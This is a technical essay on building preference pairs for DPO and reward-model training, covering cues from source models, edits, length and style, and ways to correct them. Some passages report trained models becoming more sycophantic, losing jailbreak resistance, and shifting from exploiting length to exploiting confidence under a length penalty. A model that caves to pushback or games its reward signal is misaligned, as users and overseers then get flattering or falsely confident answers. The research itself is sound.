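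A test on movie reviews used eight sampled responses to each of 175 prompts, with one pair labeled per prompt. Picking the pair by this criterion gave a better trade-off between reward and drift than picking an arbitrary one. On HH-RLHF, half or 60% of 160,800 existing pairs were selected for training. GPT-4.1 preferred the resulting model's answers more often than those of a model trained on an arbitrary subset of the same size. In simulations, sampling the answers the model was most likely to write performed poorly.

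The criterion gives credit for any difference the model can represent, including style, on the assumption that the labels will show which differences matter. DCRM instead penalizes textual distance that brings no extra reward. If the judge prefers bold type, I would trust DCRM more.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) selects from pairs that already have labels. It uses a preference-trained model to compute an implicit reward for both responses, then keeps the pairs where the chosen response has the smallest lead, $\Delta r$. These pairs have more influence on training because the loss gradient carries a factor $\sigma(-\beta\,\Delta r)$. Training on the selected 10% of the data matched or beat training on all of it in over 67.5% of cases, across four datasets and for both DPO and separate reward models.

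This is consistent with the finding that quality gaps help. A small implicit gap means that the pair was hard for the selecting model, which could easily happen when a correct answer in a plain style is paired with a wrong one in an attractive style. If the selecting model relies on source cues, the method should tend to discard pairs that those cues already rank correctly. The risk is label noise, because the method ranks pairs by signed gap and puts first those where the selecting model's preference contradicts the label.

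Won and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether DPO needs strong contrasts or fine distinctions, and derive an answer that depends on neither. If the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ writes the chosen responses and $\pi^*$ is the model the developer wants, the ideal source of rejected responses is

$$\pi_l(y) \propto \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}$$

The rejected responses should differ from the chosen ones only in the ways the developer wants to change. Sampling from the distribution of such responses requires already knowing $\pi^*$, but this ideal explains why a wide gap between chosen and rejected responses helps only if it is mostly a difference in quality.

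### What open recipes do, and the side effects

Tülu 3 and the very similar OLMo 2 recipe use a judge and a large pool of generators. Olmo 3 combines this approach with pairs in which a stronger model's response is always chosen over a weaker model's. Its preference data include 125,000 pairs with Qwen3-32B chosen over Qwen3-0.6B, 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 judged from a pool of 23 open models, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. *Olmo 3* reports that high contrast between chosen and rejected responses was critical, and its developers lowered the quality of the rejected responses in the judged pairs. The two kinds of data improved different benchmarks, and combining them worked best overall.

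*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* traced an increase in sycophancy to the large-small half of the data. The researchers asked each model 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then objected with lines such as "Are you sure?" and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after. Training only on the large-small pairs raised it to 35%, while training only on the judged pairs produced less than half of the 20-point increase.

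Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the student apparently learned this difference. When the labels were swapped so that the small model's responses were preferred, the student's rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. Yet the chosen responses were no more agreeable than the rejected ones, and removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs didn't help.

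*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports a similar case. Training Tülu to prefer Qwen2.5 3B's responses over 1.5B's left its refusal of plainly harmful requests unchanged but lowered its average jailbreak-resistance score from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the shared prompts probably account for some of the drop. The researchers suspect the rest came from the generators, because the 3B model is itself easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model.

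Open recipes have a few ways to limit such effects. Tülu 3 recommends a version of DPO that divides each response's log ratio by its length, which weakens the pull toward longer answers. Its chosen and rejected responses also have almost the same average length, 444 and 441 tokens. Neither measure addresses sycophancy. The study that measured sycophancy suggests using teachers with similar sycophancy rates, or a judge and a large pool. The official Tülu 3 model, trained on judged pairs, became slightly less sycophantic during DPO, but its rate more than doubled when the study replaced those pairs with ones that prefer Qwen3-32B's responses to Qwen3-0.6B's.

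Same-generator pairs are the extreme case of the first suggestion, since both responses come from one model with a single rate. The study included no training on such pairs, and a judge that prefers agreeable answers could still reintroduce the problem.

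## Making the rejected response by altering or re-prompting

If random sampling doesn't give a wide enough quality gap, a developer can have the same model produce a worse answer on purpose. The developer then doesn't need anyone to label the pair, because they already know which answer is supposed to lose. But the instruction or edit that made the answer worse leaves traces in every rejected response, much as the source model does under fixed-source labels.

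### Ways to produce the gap

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) gave one model two opposing prompts. For the boiled-egg question, one prompt might ask for an accurate answer and the other for an inaccurate one. The developer then deletes the words added to the question, stores both answers under the original question, and marks the answer to the positive prompt as chosen without anyone judging the answers. They advise wording the two prompts almost identically, so that the answers differ in little besides the intended quality.

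RLCD compared this with having the model answer the same prompt twice and judge its own answers. Training on the RLCD pairs gave better results for harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlining, whether a 7- or 30-billion-parameter model wrote the pairs. Models of that size were poor judges in 2023, so a label set by the prompt could easily be more accurate than their verdicts. The label can still be wrong, such as when a model asked for a bad answer gives a good one.

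*Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), from researchers at Meta, has a model change the instruction into a related one, answer the new version as well as it can, and use that answer as the rejected response to the original. For example, if the original question is how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk and the new one asks about a runny yolk, "six minutes" is a good answer to the new question but a wrong answer to the original. Both responses are attempts at a good answer, so the rejected one should not sound careless.

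The Meta team used such pairs to train a judge that compares two responses and explains its choice. Without human preference labels, they raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score on RewardBench, a test of preference judgments, from 75.4 to 88.3. In a smaller comparison on reasoning prompts, training on pairs made by changing the instruction gave a score of 83.8, while training on pairs made by directly requesting a bad answer gave 80.7. These results are for a judge given both responses at once, and a reward model that scores each response separately may learn something different.

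A developer can also edit a good answer to make it worse, for example by changing 11 minutes to 4 or deleting a necessary step. For the POVID dataset of questions about images, OpenAI's GPT-4V inserted mistakes, such as wrong colors or objects, into about 17,000 reference answers.

*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024) uses the model being trained to write the rejected response. With about 99% of the image hidden, the model receives the first part of each sentence in the reference answer and completes the rest. If the result is too similar in meaning to the reference, the model generates another. The rejected response keeps the structure of the reference, and its errors are ones the model tends to make when it relies on learned patterns instead of the image. The two responses still don't come entirely from the same generator, because the reference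 answer supplies the preferred sentence endings and the model supplies the rejected ones.

CLAIR, a method from *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024), instead makes the chosen response by improving the rejected one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the rejected responses to 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4-turbo improved each one with as few changes as possible. For the egg question, the revision would change 4 minutes to 11 and leave the rest alone.

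Training on these pairs with a variant of DPO raised Llama's score on MixEval-Hard, a broad test of ability, by 7.65% and closed 45% of its gap to GPT-4-turbo. The revisions worked better than pairs of sampled answers ranked by a judge, and better than pairs whose chosen answer GPT-4-turbo had written from scratch. Both sides of a CLAIR pair share most of their wording, which removes much of the difference in style between the two models. However, the words GPT-4-turbo added appear only in chosen responses, so training can still reward the model for recognizing them.

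### When the learner detects the edit

The main objection to all these methods is that a learner may detect the edit or the prompt instead of the fault. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), which describes a model that handles images and text, gives this as the reason for not using inserted errors. According to the report, reward models trained on such pairs tend to learn the patterns that separate edited responses from originals, and often generalize poorly. In support, it cites three studies that trained reward models to judge answers about images.

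Amirloo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, having trained reward models on three datasets and tested each one on held-out pairs from all three. The unedited answer is always the better one in POVID and always the worse one in RLHF-V, where people corrected mistakes in a model's answers. VLFeedback contains sampled answers from 12 models, ranked by GPT-4V. The table gives accuracy for reward models built on LLaVA 1.5-7B.

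| Training data | POVID test | RLHF-V test | VLFeedback test |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID (inserted errors) | 99% | 24% | 56% |
| RLHF-V (human corrections) | 12% | 86% | 52% |
| VLFeedback (ranked samples) | 61% | 54% | 81% |

A model that had learned nothing useful would score about 50% on an unfamiliar dataset. Scores of 24% and 12% mean that the models had learned something that made them usually prefer the rejected response. The researchers suspect that the POVID model learned to prefer original text and the RLHF-V model learned to prefer corrected text.

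Length could explain part of this. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chosen response is longer in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. Always picking the shorter response would be right for about 68% of POVID pairs but only 32% of RLHF-V pairs. However, the reward models scored even lower than that on each other's data, and accuracy on POVID stayed high after Li and colleagues balanced the lengths.

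They also trained and tested a reward model on POVID with all the images removed. It ranked 99.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 100% with the images. Text alone usually isn't enough to determine whether a car in a picture is red, so the model must have relied on other cues in the text. The researchers found that GPT-4V's insertions often added descriptive details irrelevant to the question, and that the reward model had learned to give responses with such details lower scores.

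Removing the images hardly affected the other datasets either. Accuracy fell only from 87.1% to 85.4% on VLFeedback, whose answers were sampled and left unedited, so sampled answers contain text-only shortcuts too. The shortcuts learned from POVID transferred worst, though. When the POVID reward model picked the best of 64 answers to each question, the picks scored 69.6 on a visual chat test, lower than the generator's 73.3 without selection. The picks improved on the generator on two other tests, so the reward model had learned something about quality.

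In *Painting with Words*, Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a broader version of the cross-test with six existing datasets and a new one, FeedQuill. To build FeedQuill, they sampled several answers, split each into individual claims, and had other vision models check every claim. The answer with the larger share of correct claims became the chosen response. The table covers most of these datasets, and its last column averages accuracy on the test pairs of the other existing datasets.

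| Training data | Where the rejected response comes from | Own test pairs | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | GPT-4V inserted errors | 99.5% | 46.9% |
| STIC | Same model, given a misleading prompt or distorted image | 99.9% | 45.6% |
| RLHF-V | Model's answer before human correction | 94.7% | 54.7% |
| CSR | Sampled answer, scored automatically | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| RLAIF-V | Sampled answer, judged by a model | 68.1% | 63.8% |
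| FeedQuill, 10,000 pairs | Sampled answer, claims checked | – | 71.3% |

STIC, the closest of these to RLCD's opposing prompts, had the highest accuracy on its own pairs and the lowest on other pairs. Re-prompting a model can evidently leave as strong a cue as editing its text. Avoiding edits doesn't guarantee transfer either, since CSR's sampled answers also transferred at chance level.

A reward model trained on natural mistakes can usually recognize inserted ones, but training on inserted mistakes doesn't teach it to recognize natural ones. Models trained on RLAIF-V and the small FeedQuill set correctly ranked 77.6% and 87.4% of POVID's pairs, while the model trained on POVID correctly ranked only 52.5% of RLAIF-V's. The edit cue may not be the only reason for this difference, because GPT-4V inserted a fairly narrow range of errors.

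The evidence from text-only models is more limited, but Menezes and colleagues' Portuguese-language model showed a similar gap between its accuracy on training pairs and its behavior on new requests.

### Why DPO can still benefit

Inserted errors worked reasonably well in DPO, even though reward models trained on them generalized badly. Amirloo and colleagues took 5,000 pairs of ranked answers from VLFeedback and replaced each rejected answer with a corrupted copy of the chosen one. On a hallucination test where higher is better, the model scored 2.75 before training, 3.00 after training on the original pairs, and 3.33 after training with the corrupted answers. Training with the corrupted answers also gave a higher score on the visual chat test, at 86.7 against 83.1. But on a test of visual knowledge and reasoning, it lowered the score from 43.9 to 38.0, while training on the original pairs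 lowered it only to 43.2.

Letting the model make its own errors instead of using GPT-4V's gave mixed results. With POVID's questions and chosen answers, the chat score rose from 81.9 to 86.3, but the hallucination score fell from 2.93 to 2.71.

POVID worked much less well for reinforcement learning. With a reward model trained on it, the language model's responses collapsed under both algorithms the researchers tried. Training with the VLFeedback reward model was stable, although that dataset is also several times larger.

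A plausible explanation is that DPO can benefit from a pair even if the model learns to avoid some odd phrases along with the mistake. The model seldom writes GPT-4V's artificial additions anyway, so learning to avoid them changes its output little. But a separate reward model has to compare two ordinary answers, and neither contains the cue it learned to rely on.

### Putting edits on both sides

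To see which remedies can work, we can add a term $d\,e(y)$ to the score in the earlier linear example, where $e$ is 1 if the response is edited and 0 otherwise. If the edited response always loses, $e_w - e_l = -1$ in every pair and $d$ becomes increasingly negative, as the source weight did with fixed-source labels.

Mixing in unedited pairs helps the model learn about quality and depend less on the cue, but it doesn't move $d$ back toward zero, because $e_w - e_l = 0$ in those pairs. Only pairs in which an edited response wins or ties can move $d$ back.

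Suppose a share $t$ of the pairs contain an original and a harmless edit of it, such as a paraphrase, and the developer labels them as ties. A tie counts as half a win for each side. For a model that can't detect quality, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(d) = -\Big(1-\frac{t}{2}\Big)\log\sigma(-d) - \frac{t}{2}\log\sigma(d)$$

With no ties, $d$ has no lower limit. If half the pairs are ties, $d$ settles at $-\ln 3 \approx -1.10$, and the model still gives an unedited answer a 75% chance of beating an equally good edited one. Harmless edits limit the bias but don't remove it. Equal numbers of damaging and improving edits would bring $d$ to zero if the learner can't tell the two kinds apart by style. Editing both responses in a pair the same way cancels the term.

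Amirloo and colleagues tried something close to this by training on POVID and RLHF-V together, so that edited text was the rejected response in one dataset and the chosen response in the other. For a reward model built on LLaVA 1.6, adding RLHF-V to POVID raised accuracy on RLHF-V from 34% to 68% and lowered accuracy on POVID only from 99% to 97%. Accuracy on VLFeedback's natural answers rose only from 59% to 63%. The model may have learned to score GPT-4V's edits low and human edits high, which would work on both datasets without much ability to judge quality.

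*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method that uses a single language model to make both kinds of change. The model lists the attributes that should determine quality for a question, such as accuracy or completeness, then worsens good answers and improves bad ones, one attribute at a time. For the egg question, one pair might put the 11-minute answer above a copy that says 4 minutes, and another might put a corrected version of the 4-minute answer above its original.

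Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Neither the 11-minute answer nor the 4-minute answer helps someone asking about tax, so training penalizes a reward model that favors one because of its wording. This works against any cue that doesn't depend on the question, even if the developer hasn't identified it. Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% in safety and 7.2% in reasoning.

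*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses the reward model to find its own mistakes. One language model, trained on the preference data, writes good responses, and another, trained on the same data with the labels reversed, writes bad ones. At each step, the method considers only the most likely next tokens, favoring those that lower the reward for good responses and those that raise it for bad ones. The method keeps good responses that score below the original rejected response and bad responses that score above the original chosen response, then adds them to the training data with the correct labels.

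Generated text appears among both the chosen and the rejected responses, and each example contradicts something the reward model relies on. The researchers altered only the 5% of pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently. On HH-RLHF and another safety dataset, the retrained models generally lost less accuracy when the test responses contained padding, repetition, capital letters or misspellings. The labels depend on both writers behaving as intended, which becomes less certain as the method steers them toward unusual text.

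### Flipped pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) edits only the rejected response, but adds an attractive style instead of an error. It selects training pairs in which neither response has a particular bias, such as jargon, and uses GPT-4o to add that bias to the rejected response. Training on these pairs counters any preference for jargon that the reward model had learned.

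The researchers tested five biases on 100 response pairs each and measured how often the reward models disagreed with the majority of three human judges. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and overall RewardBench scores hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

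The two increases occurred because the responses with lists were always the rejected ones in training. People often preferred the lists, and the original reward models already matched those preferences fairly well, so further training against lists made the models penalize them too much.

A reward model could also have learned to give lower scores to GPT-4o's rewrites in general, but that wouldn't explain the improvements, because both responses in each test pair were GPT-4o rewrites.

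### Natural errors and better tests

ByteDance Seed mostly replaced inserted errors with ones the model made itself. It collected questions with known answers, sampled several responses to each, and ranked correct, properly formatted responses first, incorrect ones in the right format second, and incorrect ones in the wrong format last. This ranking deliberately rewards format as well as correctness. The company still uses some editing, since human annotators also pick out a response that needs little editing to correct or improve.

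Relying on one model's natural errors makes coverage a problem again. Ye and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model with reward models built from its own sampled answers, from other models' answers, or from both. Using its own answers gave better results than using other models' answers on hallucination (2.74 against 2.53) and visual chat (75.1 against 71.5). Other models' answers did much better on detailed captioning (34.8 against 26.3). Using both was best on all three tests. The paper doesn't say whether individual pairs mixed generators, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of source cues.

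High accuracy on held-out pairs made the same way as the training pairs is no evidence that a reward model has learned quality, since POVID and STIC both produced nearly perfect scores on such pairs. A better test uses unedited mistakes, ideally from several generators and with correctness checked independently.

Developers can also check for cues by hiding whatever the learner needs to recognize the fault, as Li and colleagues did with images. For text, a developer could hide the question. A classifier that sees only the responses should do poorly on changed-instruction pairs, because each response is a good answer to some question. If it does well, the pairs contain a cue to which response was rejected.

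Li and colleagues turned this check into a training method. They trained an image-blind reward model alongside the normal one and gave each pair the weight

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{blind}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{blind}}}$$

where the two losses are those of the blind and the normal model on that pair. If the blind model's loss is 0.05 and the normal model's is 0.5, the weight is only 0.09. If the blind model's loss is 2, the weight is 0.8. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the shortcut gets wrong. Across the three datasets, average accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, at a cost of 1.2 points on familiar data. This is probably the most practical option for a developer who already has edited pairs and can't make new ones, but it can also give extra weight to wrong labels.

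### The cue each method leaves behind

Changing the instructions seems to be the safest one-sided method, although it has not been through the kind of cross-dataset test that revealed problems with POVID and STIC. For a separate reward model, the best-justified approach is to combine edits in both directions with natural errors, which show the model what real mistakes look like.

| Method | Cue that remains | What would expose it |
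|---|---|---|
| Opposing prompts | A careless or exaggerated tone in answers that were meant to be bad | Natural bad answers written in a normal tone |
| Changed instruction | Little in the style, but the rejected answer is off-topic in a recognizable way | On-topic answers with a wrong fact |
| Inserted errors or deletions | Added details, broken flow or missing text in the rejected answer | Harmless edits, and corrected answers that should win |
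| Errors made with the evidence hidden | The model's own wording in the rejected answer, reference wording in the chosen one | Pairs in which the model wrote both answers |
| Minimal revision by a stronger model | The reviser's wording in the chosen answer | Revisions that make an answer worse |
| Flipped pairs | The added style always loses | Questions for which people prefer that style |
| Edits in both directions | Any difference in style between improving and damaging edits | Unedited mistakes from a new generator |

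## Matching length and format within pairs

To remove cues from existing pairs, a developer can match the two responses in each pair on length and format, so that neither feature can be the reason one was preferred. Matching takes little effort and usually doesn't change their wording, but it discards a non-random subset of the pairs.

### How developers match pairs

The simplest method is to drop pairs whose lengths differ too much. For chat and multi-turn data, the Olmo 3 team kept only pairs that differed by at most 100 tokens. At least a fifth of the unfiltered pairs differed by more than 500, so the filter must have removed many. The team tried several cutoffs and chose among the resulting models partly by reading their answers. According to *Olmo 3*, after DPO, length control made answers much shorter but lowered scores on the mathematics tests AIME and MATH. After reinforcement learning,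 however, the length-controlled model did better, perhaps because shorter answers made better use of the 8,000-token limit.

Another method is to sample answers to a prompt until two have similar lengths. If the lengths of one model's answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, two random answers fall within 20 tokens of each other about 11% of the time. Five answers form ten pairs, so roughly two thirds of prompts will have a match. But the matching answers are seldom the best and the worst. If length is unrelated to quality, the expected quality gap between them is no larger than between two random answers, which is about half the gap between the best and worst of five.

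A developer can also ask for a target length, such as "about 60 words", and delete the request before training. The request must be the same for both responses, or it becomes a cue. To meet the target, a model may pad a poor answer or cut a necessary step from a good one.

Stripping markup removes headings, bold type and list symbols from both responses. It can make code and tables unreadable, and the reward model will have to score formatted answers after training only on plain ones.

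### When averages agree but pairs do not

Matching the average length of chosen and rejected responses is much weaker than matching each pair, as four invented pairs show.

| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I boil an egg? | 120 words | 60 words | +60 |
| How do I repot a fern? | 140 words | 80 words | +60 |
| What is the capital of Peru? | 20 words | 80 words | −60 |
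| Is 91 a prime number? | 40 words | 100 words | −60 |

Both columns average 80 words, but a learner can get every label right by picking the longer answer to how-to questions and the shorter answer to factual ones. It can also ignore the prompt and pick the response whose length is farther from 80 words, which is always the chosen one. A 20-word limit on the difference within each pair would remove all four pairs. The length control that failed in Wang and colleagues' safety experiments matched only average lengths.

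Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tried a stricter form of dataset-level matching. They grouped pairs by length difference in 10-token bins and discarded pairs until, for example, the chosen response was 20 tokens longer than the rejected one as often as it was 20 tokens shorter. The four invented pairs would also pass this test. They trained reward models on human-labeled answers from WebGPT, answers from Stack Exchange ranked by votes, and pairs made with RLCD's opposing prompts. The correlations below are between reward and length among eight answers to the same prompt.

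| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Reward-length correlation, original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Reward-length correlation, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

In the WebGPT data, the longer answer won only slightly more than half the time, but the reward model still relied heavily on length. Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models were unsure about most training pairs and that their confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly followed length. A small length imbalance can evidently have a large effect when quality is hard to learn, for example when the labels are noisy.

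Balancing the WebGPT data removed the length preference but left accuracy near chance, perhaps partly because there were fewer pairs. Balancing worked well on Stack Exchange. A language model trained against a reward model trained on the balanced data wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257, and simulated judges preferred its answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed, perhaps because the opposing prompts had tied length to other features, such as a helpful tone, that balancing didn't remove.

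The researchers also tried adding pairs instead of discarding them. In each new pair, they labeled the original rejected response as better than a response to an unrelated prompt. This lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43 without reducing accuracy on any of the three datasets. The method probably works for the same reason as Crome's ties on unrelated questions.

### When the longer answer is better

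A 120-word answer about boiling an egg may be longer than the 25-word answer it is paired with because it also explains how to stop the cooking in cold water. Dropping the pair prevents the reward model from learning that the extra step is useful, and cutting the longer answer to 25 words removes the step.

Researchers don't know how much of the preference for longer answers to remove. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so the ideal correlation between length and reward may not be zero. Researchers can't determine the right amount from the labels alone, because the judge may be biased. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports that training on the same weak Qwen responses produced a model whose answers were about 200 characters longer when GPT-4o labeled those responses than when the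 labels were based on model size.

*BA-DPO* (2026) describes a method that learns how strongly to correct for length. On MultiPref, a dataset labeled by real annotators, the learned correction settled between 0.69 and 0.81. Counting every win by a longer response as bias would have given 0.99. A competing method, R-DPO, removed 77–89% of the extra length that ordinary DPO produced, but it overcorrected, so the model preferred shorter responses.

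Filtering pairs by length difference also changes the mix of prompts. Suppose half the prompts need short answers and half need long ones. Within pairs, the length differences are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 30 tokens for short answers and 300 for long ones. A 100-token limit then keeps nearly all the short-answer pairs but only 26% of the long-answer pairs, so long-answer prompts fall from 50% of the dataset to 21%. The reward model is therefore trained on fewer essays and detailed explanations.

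A proportional limit, such as 20% of the longer response, would avoid much of this shift. The Olmo 3 team avoided some of it by exempting mathematics and code, where long answers are often necessary, but those pairs could still teach a preference for longer answers.

### Newer reward models can penalize length

*One Bias After Another* tested the common assumption that biased reward models favor long answers. It used grade-school math problems, where a long answer and a short one can be equally correct. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 100 solutions to each problem, and the researchers picked one correct solution and one wrong one. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The same model then expanded each correct solution, to an average of 477 words. Because one model wrote all three answers, a reward model could not use authorship to identify the correct one.

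The table shows how often each of five reward models scored the correct answer higher than the wrong one, before and after a correction for length.

| Reward model | Short correct answer, before | Short, after | Long correct answer, before | Long, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
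| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers when they were about equally long, but it picked the correct answer 84% of the time when that answer was much longer. All four newer models did worse when the correct answer was much longer, and the accuracy of AllenAI's model fell by 25 points. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the researchers conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. It is reasonable for a reward model to penalize padding somewhat, but not so much that it prefers a wrong answer.

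The newer models penalize length only on some kinds of prompt. On RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, their scores rose with length, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.47. So a developer has to measure the bias on the relevant kind of prompt before choosing a correction. Subtracting points for length would help the DeBERTa model but worsen AllenAI's problem with mathematics.

Perfectly matched pairs can't fix either fault, because they leave the length weight $c$ from the linear example at its starting value, just as same-generator pairs do with $b$. Balanced pairs of unequal length do train $c$, but they can push it below zero if longer answers are often better, as balancing by generator does to $b$.

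### Correcting the finished reward model

The correction in the table changes the reward model after training. The researchers took the average internal representation of the long correct answers, subtracted that of the short ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ that represents length. They then removed it from the representation $h$ of every new response:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

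The formula corrects bias in either direction, so it lowered the DeBERTa model's scores for long answers and raised the newer models' scores for them. The AllenAI model's accuracy on long correct answers rose from 56% to 76%, with no loss on short ones. Its average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Removing the DeBERTa model's length preference left its accuracy below 50%, because it had no other way to tell correct mathematical answers from incorrect ones.

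Like length matching, these corrections can reduce the correlation between reward and length across a dataset without reducing it among answers to the same prompt. An earlier method estimates how reward depends on length across all prompts and subtracts that trend. On chat answers, it cut the average size of the correlation across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04, but among 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12. Removing the length direction lowered this within-prompt correlation to 0.04. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, removing the direction raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of that gain came from the DeBERTa model.

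*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) describes CIRM, which targets five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type and words repeated from the question. CIRM finds the neurons whose activity tracks these features most closely, under 2% of the total, and fixes each one at its median value. The table gives results for the reward model FsfairX on RM-Bench. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the easy pairs, and the worse answer does in the hard pairs.

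| Correction | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Subtracting the overall length trend | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Subtracting the trend mostly replaced one bias with its opposite: accuracy rose 30 points on hard pairs and fell 29 on easy ones, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. CIRM avoided that trade-off, but largely because it changed very little. Its effect on training was somewhat larger. When Llama-3-8B was trained with DPO on pairs labeled by FsfairX, CIRM raised its length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 37.8% to 39.5%. The fixed penalty raised that rate to 44.0% but lowered the ordinary win rate, while CIRM raised both.

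*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) compares a correction with retraining on new data. The method edits only the final layer, which turns a representation into a score. It learns separate edits for seven attributes, including length, formatting and confidence. For each new dataset, it then picks the edits for the attributes that most affect the scores, without using any labels.

| Change to the reward model | RM-Bench, hard pairs | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
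|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with added pairs from existing data | +4.2 | +4.8 | +4.6 |
| Retraining with rewritten responses | +2.0 | +4.2 | +3.5 |
| BiasReducer | +8.3 | +18.0 | +6.9 |

These gains are in percentage points, averaged over five reward models. The gains are larger for correction than for retraining, but neither retraining method matched lengths within pairs. The largest gain also comes from a test that can't detect overcorrection. In every Arena-StyleConflict pair, people preferred the shorter response, and the other is at least 1.3 times as long, so a reward model that always chose the shorter response would score 100%.

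Liu and colleagues' training results are more convincing. Qwen3-4B wrote 331 words on average when trained against the original reward model and 285 when trained against the edited one, and its quality rating was higher with the edited model, at 4.53 out of 10 compared with 4.29. For a Llama model, the edited reward model reduced length from 318 to 291 words and left quality the same.

DPO has no separate reward model to edit, so developers change the loss instead. Curci and colleagues used the length-normalized loss that Tülu 3 recommends, but their fixed-source pairs still gave poor results.

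A length penalty can shorten answers but make them worse in other ways. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that already gave long mathematics answers lower scores, and subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Neither change occurred without the penalty. The researchers believe training shifted from exploiting length to exploiting confidence, although shorter answers also have less room for caveats.

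One review of 30 published methods proves that no score on a fixed set of responses can show whether a correction removed a reward model's bias, shifted it or overcorrected it. None of the 30 methods was published with enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart. The review recommends using the corrected reward model to train at least two language models, or to select among their answers, and then checking length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. Matched training data should have to pass the same test, since a model that can no longer use length may rely on tone or wording instead.

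## Rewriting both responses into one style

Matching length and format leaves each model's wording unchanged. Developers can also have one language model rewrite both responses in the same plain style, so that they differ mainly in content. In tests, language models acting as judges favored their own answers less after such a rewrite. But no one seems to have tested whether training a reward model on pairs rewritten this way improves it.

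### The procedure

1. Choose a rewriter that wrote neither response. A model has little to change when it restyles its own text, so its habits would survive on one side of the pair.
2. Give the rewriter each response in a separate call, with the same instruction and settings. Leave out the label, the generator's name and the other response, from which it could copy facts.
3. Compare each rewrite with its original, and check that claims, numbers, omissions and mistakes all survive.
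4. Train a classifier to name the generator from the rewritten text, and test it on new prompts.
5. Have a judge that wrote neither response label the rewritten pair.

For the boiled-egg pair, the instruction might ask the rewriter to use plain sentences without greetings, headings or bold type, and to keep every claim and error. Response A would lose "Certainly!" and its numbered steps but keep the 11 minutes. Response B must keep its wrong time of 4 minutes, and it should stay short because it has less information. The rewriter may well correct the time, so developers need to estimate how often it makes such changes.

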